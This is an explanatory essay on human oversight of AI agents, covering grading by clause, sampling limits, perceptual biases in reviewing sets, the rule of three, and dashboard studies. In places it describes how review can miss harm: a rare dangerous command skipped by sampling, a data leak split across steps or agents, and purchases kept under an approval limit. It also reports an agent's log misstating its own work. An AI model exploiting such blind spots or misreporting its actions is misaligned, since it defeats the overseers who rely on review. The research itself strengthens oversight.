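Grading a summary clause by clause is slow. In the test with planted errors, the median time was 41 seconds a clause, so a 20-clause summary would take about 14 minutes to grade. Reading the same summary takes about one minute at the average speed Brysbaert reports. Much of the extra time is presumably spent finding the relevant passage in a source thousands of words long.

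To save time, Krishna and colleagues highlighted the sentences in the source that seemed to match each clause. The highlights cut the time per clause from 116 seconds to 85 for the first five clauses but made no real difference overall, probably because the graders soon knew the source well enough to manage without them. Highlights that the researchers chose by hand did not improve accuracy. Three of the five graders who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the entire source and could not rely on the highlights. Dividing a job into small questions therefore doesn't necessarily remove the need to understand the whole.

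The other was to grade a random part of each summary. With half the clauses graded, the ranking of summaries stayed close to the ranking from full grading, with a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.78 to 0.89. Ignoring ties, about 89 to 94 of every 100 pairs of summaries kept the same order. The spread between graders rose by 30 to 40%, about the increase expected from halving any random sample. For the article summaries, rating the summary as a whole gave more consistent scores than grading 30% of the clauses or less.

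Grading a sample works for estimating average quality, but it is much less suitable for finding a rare fault. Krishna and colleagues warn that it may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though they did not consider this a difficulty in 2023, when the summaries they tested had many errors. If a trace has 100 steps and one dangerous command, a reviewer who reads a random half has a 50% chance of never seeing the command. If three reviewers each read an independently chosen random half, the chance that at least one of them sees it rises to seven in eight. But together they do one and a half times the work of reading the whole trace once, and a reviewer who sees the command must still recognise that it is dangerous.

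### Correct in parts, relevant as a whole

*CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to medical questions, found that the best unit to grade depends on what people are judging. Experts graded answers several paragraphs long, either as a whole or in smaller units, with two versions of the finer grading. The study measured agreement between experts on a scale where 0 is what random marking would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

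| What the experts judged | Whole answer | Smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is correct | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Whether it is relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Whether it communicates the risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Smaller units improved agreement on correctness but severely reduced it on relevance. This is probably because an expert can check a statement about a drug dose on its own, but needs the rest of the answer to judge whether a sentence is relevant. A sentence on how a drug works may be padding in one answer and essential in another, where it helps explain a side effect. Without that context, each expert has to guess how strict to be. Agreement on risks was poor with either method. The experts may have disagreed about what counts as an adequate warning, which changing the unit would not resolve.

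Long summaries and medical answers thus give the same result for factual accuracy. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness and caution that their findings may not apply to a summary's coherence or coverage of important points. The relevance result in *CQA-Eval* suggests this caution was justified. In the medical study, grading a sample of each answer also preserved reliability, at about the cost of grading whole answers, so the saving from sampling does not seem specific to summaries.

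Step-by-step review of an agent's trace suits questions that a reviewer can answer from one step, such as whether a command deleted a file or sent data to an outside server. Like relevance, whether the agent did what the user wanted is harder to judge this way. A reviewer could mark all 40 steps of a run as correct and find at the end that the agent had built the wrong feature. But a reviewer who judges only the run as a whole can miss a wrong step because it is a small part of the run.

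*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines how well overall and detailed grading match for long research reports written by AI. It had five experts, most of them computer scientists, compare reports from three systems on the same question. In one task, they ranked the reports by overall preference. In another, they first graded each report for relevance, for how much of the answer it covered and for its citations, and then ranked the three. Having both rankings is useful because an expert who has just spent an hour on citations may give them more weight in the overall verdict, much as a detailed branch of a value tree attracts more weight.

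The same study separates two levels of agreement between people and an automatic grader. Instance-level agreement is how closely their scores match on each report, and system-level agreement is how closely their average scores for each system match. If people give a system's two reports 9 and 3, and the automatic grader gives them 3 and 9, both averages are 6, so the grader appears perfect at the system level even though it is wrong about each report. Accurate averages may be enough for a company deciding which system to buy, but a reviewer deciding whether to rely on one report needs a grader that is accurate on individual reports.

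## Judging a whole from its parts

Reviewers often need to judge a whole set of outputs, such as everything an agent produced this week. People can form a fairly accurate impression of a set while knowing little about the individual outputs, so they can miss a fault that is in only one of them. Some faults appear only when several outputs are considered together.

### The average without the members

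Ensemble perception is the ability to judge a group of similar things at a glance. In *Seeing Sets*, Ariely (2001) tested it on two students, who saw each set of 4 to 16 spots for half a second and then saw a single spot. In one task, they decided whether the single spot was larger or smaller than the set's average, and in another, whether the set had included a spot of that size.

The students were good at judging the average. They could detect differences from it of about 4 to 6% when the spots were similar in size and 6 to 12% when the sizes varied widely, and larger sets were no harder to judge. But even with only four spots, they could not tell sizes that had been in the set from sizes in between, even though the sizes differed by at least 18%, about three times the smallest difference people can usually detect. The students did know the range, and tended to reject spots larger or smaller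 than any in the set.

An average can be accurate even when a person's impression of each item is poor, because the errors partly cancel out. Ariely tested whether this was the whole explanation by simulating an observer who misjudges every spot by a certain percentage. Cancellation explained only part of the difference between averages and single spots, since matching the results required an error of 12% for averages but 40% for single spots.

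Two students are a tiny sample, but Whitney and Yamanashi Leib (2018), in *Ensemble Perception*, review many later experiments with similar results. They estimate that when people judge the average of a set, they are about as accurate as if they had averaged only the square root of the number of items, for example ten items out of 100. Researchers still dispute such estimates, which vary with the task and the method.

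People also give unusual items less weight, at least with colours and faces. *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* (2026) describes this as a useful way of ignoring noise. This could mislead a reviewer, though, because the unusual item may be the dangerous one.

### From spots to text

According to Whitney and Yamanashi Leib, ensemble perception also lets people judge the average expression of a crowd of faces, the average direction of a group of walking figures and, after a quarter-second look, how lifelike a collection of animals and objects is.

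Judging a whole from its parts also seems to work for numbers. In *Adaptive Spontaneous Transitions between Two Mechanisms of Numerical Averaging*, people estimated the average of two-digit numbers shown at 2 to 10 per second. At the slowest speed, accuracy fell as the list grew from four numbers to eight, then rose again from eight to sixteen. The proposed explanation is that people calculate the average of short lists, which strains working memory, and rely on an intuitive sense of quantity for long ones.

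None of these experiments used passages of text or traces (records of what an agent did). People can recognise a facial expression at a glance, but they have to read a trace to understand it. Someone who scrolls past fifty traces can probably take in their length, colours and number of error messages, but not whether the agents behaved well. A reviewer's opinion of all fifty is therefore more likely to come from the few they read and remember than from anything like ensemble perception.

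A group can also affect how people see one of its members. In *Emotional judgments of scenes are influenced by unintentional averaging* (Alwis and Haberman, 2020), people rated the emotional tone of pictures shown one at a time, then rated them again when they appeared in groups of four. On most trials, the second rating moved towards the average of the surrounding pictures, although people had been asked to rate only one. If people judge traces the same way, a slightly worrying trace might seem less worrying among three harmless ones.

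### Averaging where adding would be right

An average is the right summary for some questions, such as how good an agent's typical answer is, but harm usually adds up. An agent that has leaked a password and made three small mistakes has done more damage than one that has only leaked the password.

People often judge a whole by averaging its parts. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) compared presenters, who put a package together, with judges, who evaluated it. Each judge saw a strong item either alone or with a weaker one added, and the presenters chose which version to offer.

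| Strong item | Weaker item | Judged alone | Judged with the weaker item | Presenters who added it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover | one free song | $242 | $177 | 92% |
| Hotel with a five-star pool | three-star restaurant | $109 a night | $92 a night | 72% |
| $750 fine for littering | two hours of community service | severity 5.8 out of 7 | 5.2 | 86% |
| $1,750 scholarship | $15 for textbooks | generosity 4.3 out of 7 | 3.3 | 64% |

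The results for the fine are the most relevant to oversight. The judges thought a fine with community service was less severe than the fine alone, but most of the government employees who acted as presenters recommended the combined penalty.

The hotel result could reflect sound judgment, because a mediocre restaurant is real evidence about a hotel's quality. The iPod result comes from only 42 judges and 12 presenters, so the $65 drop is very uncertain. The fine and scholarship results are harder to dismiss. However, the presenters saw both versions, while each judge saw only one. Anyone comparing the two scholarships can see that $1,765 is more than $1,750, so part of the gap between presenters and judges may come from the comparison rather than from their roles.

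Suppose agent A's record contains one incident with a severity of 9 out of 10. Agent B's record contains the same incident and three others with a severity of 2.

| | Total severity | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 9 |
| Agent B | 15 | 3.75 |

A reviewer who forms a general impression of each record could conclude that B is the safer agent. In a later experiment, Weaver and colleagues told some people to memorise the components before judging, and their answers came closer to adding the components together. A review form could similarly ask people to write down each incident before they rate the agent. Showing the two records side by side might also help.

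The same problem could affect a monitor's explanations for its alerts. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) found in *Top 10 reasons* that public agencies made their appeals to vote or quit smoking less persuasive by adding fairly good reasons to very good ones. A reviewer may therefore find an alert more convincing if it gives two strong reasons than if it gives those two plus eight weaker ones.

### Irrelevant detail

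Useless information can also weaken the effect of strong evidence on people's judgments, which psychologists call the dilution effect. In experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley, people made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Their predictions became more moderate when they also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants he kept.

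Having to justify a judgement can make this dilution worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had 160 students make predictions about a student, using details that at least 80% of people in a pretest had called worthless, such as how often the student played tennis. Participants who expected to justify their predictions diluted them more. They also made more use of additional relevant facts, so accountability led them to use more information without making them better at telling which of it mattered.

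Companies that make reviewers answerable for what they approve could get the same mixed result. The reviewers might read more of the trace but also give weight to routine steps that have no bearing on the suspicious one.

*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that dilution comes partly from a normal rule of conversation, that people mention things because they are relevant. The rule is reasonable when a colleague has chosen what to mention, but less so when software has logged everything. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue instead that the extra details in the original experiments made the student seem less typical of hard-working or lazy students, and that more typical details can remove the effect or reverse it. On this account, an agent that copies a password file and then writes careful documentation might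 worry a reviewer less because the run no longer resembles an attack.

### What an average hides

Even a correctly calculated average can mislead. Suppose a system has 50 components that each work 99% of the time, and one of them stops working altogether. The mean becomes:

(49 × 99% + 0%) ÷ 50 = 97.02%

The mean would also be about 97% if every component had become slightly less reliable, in which case there may be no single thing to repair. A failed component, however, needs immediate repair. The median is even less useful here because it stays at 99%. Reporting the reliability of the worst component and how many components fall below some minimum would reveal the failure.

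How much the failure matters depends on how the components fit together. If each request uses only one component and few requests use the broken one, most users won't notice. If every request needs all 50, every request now fails. Before the failure, only 61% would have succeeded (0.99⁵⁰), assuming the components fail independently.

Averages can also reverse a comparison. In this invented example, a company has replaced one version of an agent with another and counts how many tasks each completed.

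| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 180 of 200 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Hard tasks | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| All tasks | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

The new version is worse at both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall success rate is 18 percentage points higher. This is Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because four fifths of the new version's tasks were easy, compared with one fifth of the old version's. On an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, the old version would score 70% and the new one 62.5%. Giving both versions the same tasks would avoid the problem.

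Splitting the results does not always give the better answer. Suppose the company calls a task "hard" if the agent took more than twenty steps. If a new version needs fewer steps, the easiest long tasks move into the short group, where they may be harder than the tasks already there. The success rate could then fall in both groups even though no task had a worse outcome. The groups should therefore depend on something fixed before the agent starts.

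People can cause a similar reversal by choosing what to use a model for. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people infer from a few of a model's answers which other questions it can handle. It describes a case in which one model is better than another on every question but makes more errors in use, because people give it questions it can't answer. For example, suppose a weaker model gets 90% of easy questions right and people trust it with nothing else. A stronger one gets 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right. If its first few answers impress people so much that half of what they ask is hard, it gets only 67.5% of their questions right, compared with 90% for the weaker model.

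### Reporting results case by case

AI developers often publish a single score for a whole test. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that such aggregates, and the lack of access to the results behind them, limit what anyone can learn about a system. In the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, co-author Anthony Cohn gives the example of software that decides on credit card applications, which could be very accurate on past decisions and still be biased against a minority. If it judged 96% of 9,800 applicants correctly but only half of the 200 from the minority, its overall accuracy would be about 95%.

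In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell makes the same point about a model that reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam. A law firm can't decide whether to use it without knowing which tasks it failed, since those tasks might be important or common in the firm's work.

Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers release a system's result on every test item, so that others can break down the results in their own way. A drawback is that developers may then train later models on the published questions. Melanie Mitchell, another co-author, acknowledges in the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research* that new publication practices can have only a limited effect when so much AI development takes place in industry.

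Since then, fuller reporting has become part of official advice. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, describes good reporting as a prerequisite for meaningful oversight. It advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and use their results responsibly. But what companies publish is still uneven. Anthropic's 2026 figures on auto mode, for example, included detailed counts for one comparison but no session numbers for another.

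### What a clean sample shows

Nobody can study every result in detail, so reviewers often check a sample. Finding no faults in it is reassuring, but a small clean sample rules out very little. If an agent's true fault rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all sound is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still compatible with the sample, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the solution is close to:

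p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no complications, or when they had yet to have a disaster themselves. The last column of the table applies the rule to an agent that produces 500,000 outputs a month.

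| Random outputs checked, all sound | Upper limit on the fault rate | Faults a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 |

Checking 30,000 outputs at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Sampling is therefore a practical way to show that faults are not common, but using it to show that they are extremely rare takes a very long time.

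The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction h of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × h). The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 39% of silent defects, and at that rate the limit for 300 apparently clean outputs would be a fault rate of 2.6%. The rule also assumes that the outputs are a random sample of the work in question. A reviewer who picks the shortest ones learns mainly about short outputs, and a sample taken before a model update doesn't cover the updated model.

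To get a best guess rather than an upper limit, reviewers can combine the sample with whatever else they know. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, saying that people should be candid rather than conservative. Suppose reviewers found 2 faults in 1,000 outputs from the previous version and none in 300 from the new one. Pooling the samples gives a rate of 2 in 1,300, or about 0.15%, instead of an upper limit of 1%. But pooling assumes that the new version resembles the old one, which may be what the reviewers are trying to find out. They could give the older results less weight, but someone would have to decide how much less.

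*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule's estimates become even more pessimistic when people add several limits together. If 300 outputs contain none of ten kinds of fault, each kind has a limit of 1%, and the sum is 10%. But since none of the ten appeared in the 300 outputs, the limit for all ten together is also 1%.

### Trusting small samples

People tend to expect a small sample to resemble the whole more closely than it usually does. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this a belief in the "law of small numbers".

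Suppose a company tries 20 agents on ten tasks each, and every agent has the same 10% chance of failing a task. The chance that an agent completes all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about seven of the agents will have a perfect record. One or two will probably have failed three times or more. A manager could easily give more freedom to the seven and withdraw the others, although all 20 are equally reliable. After 100 tasks each, hardly any agent would have a perfect record.

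People can make the same mistake without a formal trial. A developer who has watched an agent complete ten tasks may start to skim its work, but an agent that fails one task in ten could easily succeed at ten in a row.

### Sampling more where the risk is higher

With a simple random sample, the reviewer spends most of their time on the most common kinds of output. In stratified sampling, the reviewer first divides the outputs into groups and then decides how many to check from each. Suppose an agent has taken 10,000 actions, of which 200 delete something or send data outside the company, and the reviewer has time to check 300.

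| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions checked, out of 200 | about 6 | all 200 |
| Other actions checked, out of 9,800 | about 294 | 100 |
| Limit on the fault rate among risky actions, if no faults appear | about 39% | 0% |
| Limit on the fault rate among other actions, if no faults appear | about 1% | 3% |

The rule of three is too rough for only six actions, so the 39% comes from the full formula. The 0% assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. The stratified sample gives far better evidence about the risky actions and somewhat worse evidence about the rest. A reviewer who finds faults and wants the overall rate has to weight each group's fault rate by its share of all actions. Otherwise the risky group, which makes up two thirds of the sample but only 2% of the actions, would dominate the result.

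The groups are only as reliable as the information used to form them. For example, a command that looks ordinary but runs a destructive setup script would go into the group that the reviewer checks least. Checking some cases from every group gives the reviewer a chance to find such mistakes.

### Faults between steps

Some harmful runs contain no step that is harmful on its own. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a temporary folder to reproduce a bug. Later it publishes that folder on the company's public website, because the folder normally contains example files for users. Either step would be acceptable without the other, but together they leak the records.

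A reviewer who judges each step alone cannot block only the leak, however careful they are. Any rule that allows copying in a run without publishing, and publishing in a run without copying, also allows both steps in the run that leaks. The reviewer could prevent the leak only by forbidding one of these useful actions altogether. To block the leak while still allowing both actions elsewhere, the reviewer has to know about the earlier step when judging the later one.

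Sampling individual steps makes this worse. A reviewer who reads a random half of the steps has about a 25% chance of seeing both of the relevant ones, and one who reads a tenth has about a 1% chance. Sampling whole runs is better, because a reviewer who picks this run gets both steps. But the reviewer still has to connect the two steps, and a run of 40 steps contains 780 pairs. If the copying happened at step 3 and the publishing at step 31, the reviewer may well have forgotten the copying by the time they reach the publishing.

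Software can track some of the earlier steps for the reviewer. It could label the temporary folder as containing customer data when the agent copies the records, and show that label when the agent asks to publish the folder. The reviewer can then see the problem from that request alone. This only works for combinations of steps that somebody anticipated, and the label can get lost if the agent rewrites the data in another form.

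Small steps can also add up. If purchases under £50 need no approval, an agent can place a hundred orders of £49 and spend £4,900 without anyone reviewing it. Each order is within the limit, and so is the average. A limit on the running total would stop this.

When several agents are involved, the steps may be in different traces. If one agent copies the records and another publishes the folder, a reviewer could read all of either trace and find nothing wrong. The reviewer would need a record of everything any agent did to the folder.

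## Dashboards and activity traces

Showing everything that agents did to one folder in a single view makes the leak of the customer records easier to see, even though the agents' separate traces contain the same information. Human factors researchers have developed several principles for arranging information in this way, mostly for aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms.

Suppose a reviewer watches 30 agents on one screen, and one of them is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. It has read 10,000 records, written 9,400 to the new database and rejected 500 as duplicates, so 100 are missing. Each count is in a different step of the agent's trace, and no step reports an error.

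### Overview before detail

The best-known rule for screens like this is "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996). The overview might give each of the 30 agents one row with its task and status. The reviewer can then hide the rows that don't matter right now and click one for details.

Shneiderman recommends making an overview 3 to 30 times coarser than the view it leads to, and adding intermediate views when the ratio is larger. A screen showing 30 agents that each take 50 steps covers 1,500 steps. The reviewer could choose one of the 30 agents, then one of five stages in its plan, then one of ten steps in that stage, and every choice would be within the range.

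Shneiderman also says that people working with a large collection need to see how items are related, keep a history of their own actions so that they can go back, and extract a subset to use elsewhere. Most current traces list steps in order, which makes it hard to see relationships such as which agents have changed the same folder.

The rule is based on design experience. Shneiderman wrote it down because he kept rediscovering it in one project after another, and he calls it only a starting point. One drawback for oversight is that reviewers open whatever looks interesting in the overview. The migration agent's row might read "finished, no errors", so a filter for failed runs would hide it, and an average over all 30 agents could hide it too.

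### Information that people use together

Once the reviewer opens the migration agent, the three counts should be close together. This follows from the proximity compatibility principle, which Christopher Wickens put forward in 1987. Andre and Wickens (1989) write in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* that people who have to combine several pieces of information do best when the display presents them as belonging together, while people who have to read one value and ignore the rest do best when that value is more separate.

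Designers can show that items are related by placing them side by side, giving them the same colour, or using the same format, such as two dials instead of a dial and a number. They can also combine two values in one object. The moving horizon in a cockpit does this because a pilot needs both values to make a level turn. It tilts to show whether the aircraft is banking and rises or falls to show whether its nose is up or down. On the monitoring screen, the three record counts could share a colour, and the agent's running cost could appear elsewhere because the reviewer reads it by itself.

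Andre and Wickens tested the principle in three experiments with a display of flight instruments. Participants either combined readings to predict whether the aircraft was likely to stall or recalled a single reading. Colour had the effect the principle predicts, but placing related instruments close together did not. Performance in both tasks depended most on how close the relevant instruments were to irrelevant ones.

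A 1970s experiment they cite suggests why. People moved a lever left or right depending on a letter in the centre of a display. Neighbouring letters that called for the opposite movement slowed their responses, and closer letters slowed them more. Putting the three counts together may achieve little if the screen also packs token totals and timers around them. Removing the clutter could help more than moving the counts. But reading an instrument is much quicker than reading a trace, so the size of the effect may be quite different when people monitor agents.

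### Shapes that show a relation

Even with the three numbers side by side, the reviewer has to add 9,400 and 500 and compare the total with 10,000. A bar chart makes this arithmetic unnecessary. One bar shows the records the agent read, and a second bar beside it stacks the records written on top of those rejected. If every record is accounted for, the bars are the same height. Here the second bar is 1% shorter, which might be a single pixel on a small screen, so the display should also magnify the gap or label it "100 missing".

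The bars work because every record the agent reads must end up somewhere, just as water flowing into a tank must either stay there or flow out. Ecological interface design is a method for building displays around rules like this one. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) trace its foundations to a 1992 article by Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, which combined two older ideas.

One idea comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people see directly what their surroundings allow them to do. A driver, for example, sees a stretch of road that is safe to enter and shrinks as other cars approach. The other is Rasmussen's division of behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. A person may react from practice, recognise a familiar situation and apply the usual response, or reason from an understanding of how the system works. Unfamiliar faults require this reasoning, which is slow and uses the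 most working memory. If the display shows the system's rules, an operator can see that one is broken even if the fault is new to them.

This is attractive for overseeing agents because nobody can list every fault in advance. A reviewer can see from the bars that something is wrong without knowing why 100 records are missing.

### Evidence from process control

Conventional control rooms leave much of this work to the operator. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*, a study based on visits to three refineries, found that none of the systems helped operators make decisions. The screens supplied data that operators had to put together themselves. Reviewers usually have to do the same with an agent's trace.

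Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, reports that operators in simulator experiments have monitored and controlled a process more effectively with ecological displays than with conventional ones. Jamieson extended the testing to professional operators on an industrial petrochemical simulator, and the results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. But Lau and Jamieson, in *Ecological Interface Design for the Condenser Subsystems of a Boiling Water Reactor*, say that evidence from industrial settings is scarce.

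The larger doubt is whether the success carries over to other kinds of work. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed the experiments and found remarkable improvements in performance where physical laws constrain the system, as in process control. Researchers had largely ignored tasks in which people's intentions set the constraints, such as searching for information.

Overseeing agents involves both strict rules and people's intentions. The record counts obey a rule as strict as any in a chemical plant, and so do budgets, since the money spent and the money left must add up to the original amount. But whether the 500 rejected records really were duplicates depends on what the company means by a duplicate. If two family members share an email address, the company may want to keep both records. No law connects the agent's actions with that intention, so a dashboard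 cannot draw the relationship as a shape.

### Half the answers wrong

Researchers have recently begun to test displays for this kind of work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. The system shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

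In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They and the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. Most of the errors came from a task to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, where ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

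In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed that only two had been added. Any display built from an agent's own account will also contain the errors in that account.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

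### Three shorter displays

The researchers then designed three summaries of a finished run. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace stayed available.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the evidence. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. It included little about the process.

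The assumptions are useful because agents make choices nobody asked for. Magentic-UI consistently treated the user as a Washington resident when pricing tickets for a children's museum, whose website lists all its prices on one page. For the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently treated the user as a non-resident. It seems to have taken the easier route each time. Both choices affect the price, and neither would look like an error in a list of steps.

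Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct on three tasks with each display. Two of the three answers were wrong.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average rank by preference (1 is best) | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

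Participants were most accurate with the specification display but took about a third longer, and the extra time may partly explain the better accuracy. They also went back to the full trace more often with it (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display), and some felt lost without the order of events.

These figures can't establish which display is best. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification display may have had easier ones. The gap of 26 percentage points on wrong answers comes to about six judgements out of 23. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. This scoring probably favours a display that reports what the agent failed to find.

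### Why a sensible process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said it was because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process.

A sensible process is weak evidence, because an agent can do the right things in the right order and still make a mistake within one of them. "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four visits, compare with the annual pass" is a good method whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong, and that the steps look sensible in 95% of runs with a correct answer and 90% of runs with a wrong one. These numbers are invented. After seeing sensible steps, the chance that the answer is wrong is:

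(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49

The reviewer has learned almost nothing but may feel much safer. The flowchart probably made this worse by showing the part of the run that looks the same in both cases and leaving out the part that differs.

Seeing the agent's process does help people notice when it has left out a step. One participant saw that the agent had skipped a required check of whether some reviewers had children. Others became suspicious when the agent took a route they would not have taken. A flowchart could therefore be a reasonable way to check a plan for gaps but a poor way to check its execution.

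Evidence on the screen misled people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the relevant information was visible. Others didn't open all the screenshots that supported a claim, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Clicking on a requirement scrolled to the relevant step and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant it was unclear whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

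Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large. Participants who caught a wrong answer did so faster with the new display (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the answer was correct (g = 0.85).

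The published averages also imply how many judgements of each type there were.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

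The hit rate was exactly the same with both displays. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

The new display's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, so a company could, for example, have sent hesitant approvals to a second reader. With the new display, that difference disappeared, and hesitant approvals would no longer have been more likely to be wrong.

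The green ticks may be the cause. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant accepted an answer after reasoning that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

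These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error-finding time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, or no improvement. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and only just excludes zero. It also seems to have been calculated as if the 22 missed errors were independent, although some participants must have missed more than one. Across all the answers, the new display saved only about 12 seconds.

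Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday work, so a display could have a larger effect there, good or bad.

### A dashboard for several agents at once

Those studies mostly concern reviewing one finished run. *ParallelPilot*, by Long and colleagues, deals with keeping track of several coding agents while they work. The researchers first interviewed 14 experienced developers, who typically ran three sessions at once and spent about 45% of their coding time working this way.

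All 14 said that keeping the sessions organised took effort. They prepared tasks, kept agents from editing the same files, wrote notes to remember what each session was doing, and arranged windows so that they could see as many as possible. They then had to decide which agent needed attention. They usually stepped in when an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. They most often missed the questions and errors, which needed the quickest response.

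Long and colleagues built a tool with a planning screen, a logger and a dashboard. The planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another and which would change the same file, so the developer can run those one after the other. The dashboard puts each task on a card under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next". A card is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when the agent needs an answer and turns green when the agent reports it has finished.

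The logger keeps three versions of each session: a one-line summary, a longer account of changes and decisions, and the raw record. This closely resembles Shneiderman's rule, with an intermediate view between the overview and the details.

Sixteen other developers then worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without it. Each project had six tickets, or requested changes, and a 20-minute limit.

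| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed a minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |

With the tool, the developers completed 63% more tickets a minute and ran about one more agent at the peak. Six of the eight who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, which would have reduced the measured gain. But the people who built the tool tested it on colleagues, most of whom had little experience of running agents in parallel. The study also didn't test the dashboard separately from the planning screen, so some of the gain may have come from dividing the work better rather than from better monitoring.

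### An agent's status and the quality of its work

The developers also rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7, and the gains were smaller for questions more closely related to the content of the work.

| Statement, abbreviated | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | +2.63 |
| I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 | +2.56 |
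| I knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | +1.06 |
| I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | +0.38 |
| My interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | +0.19 |

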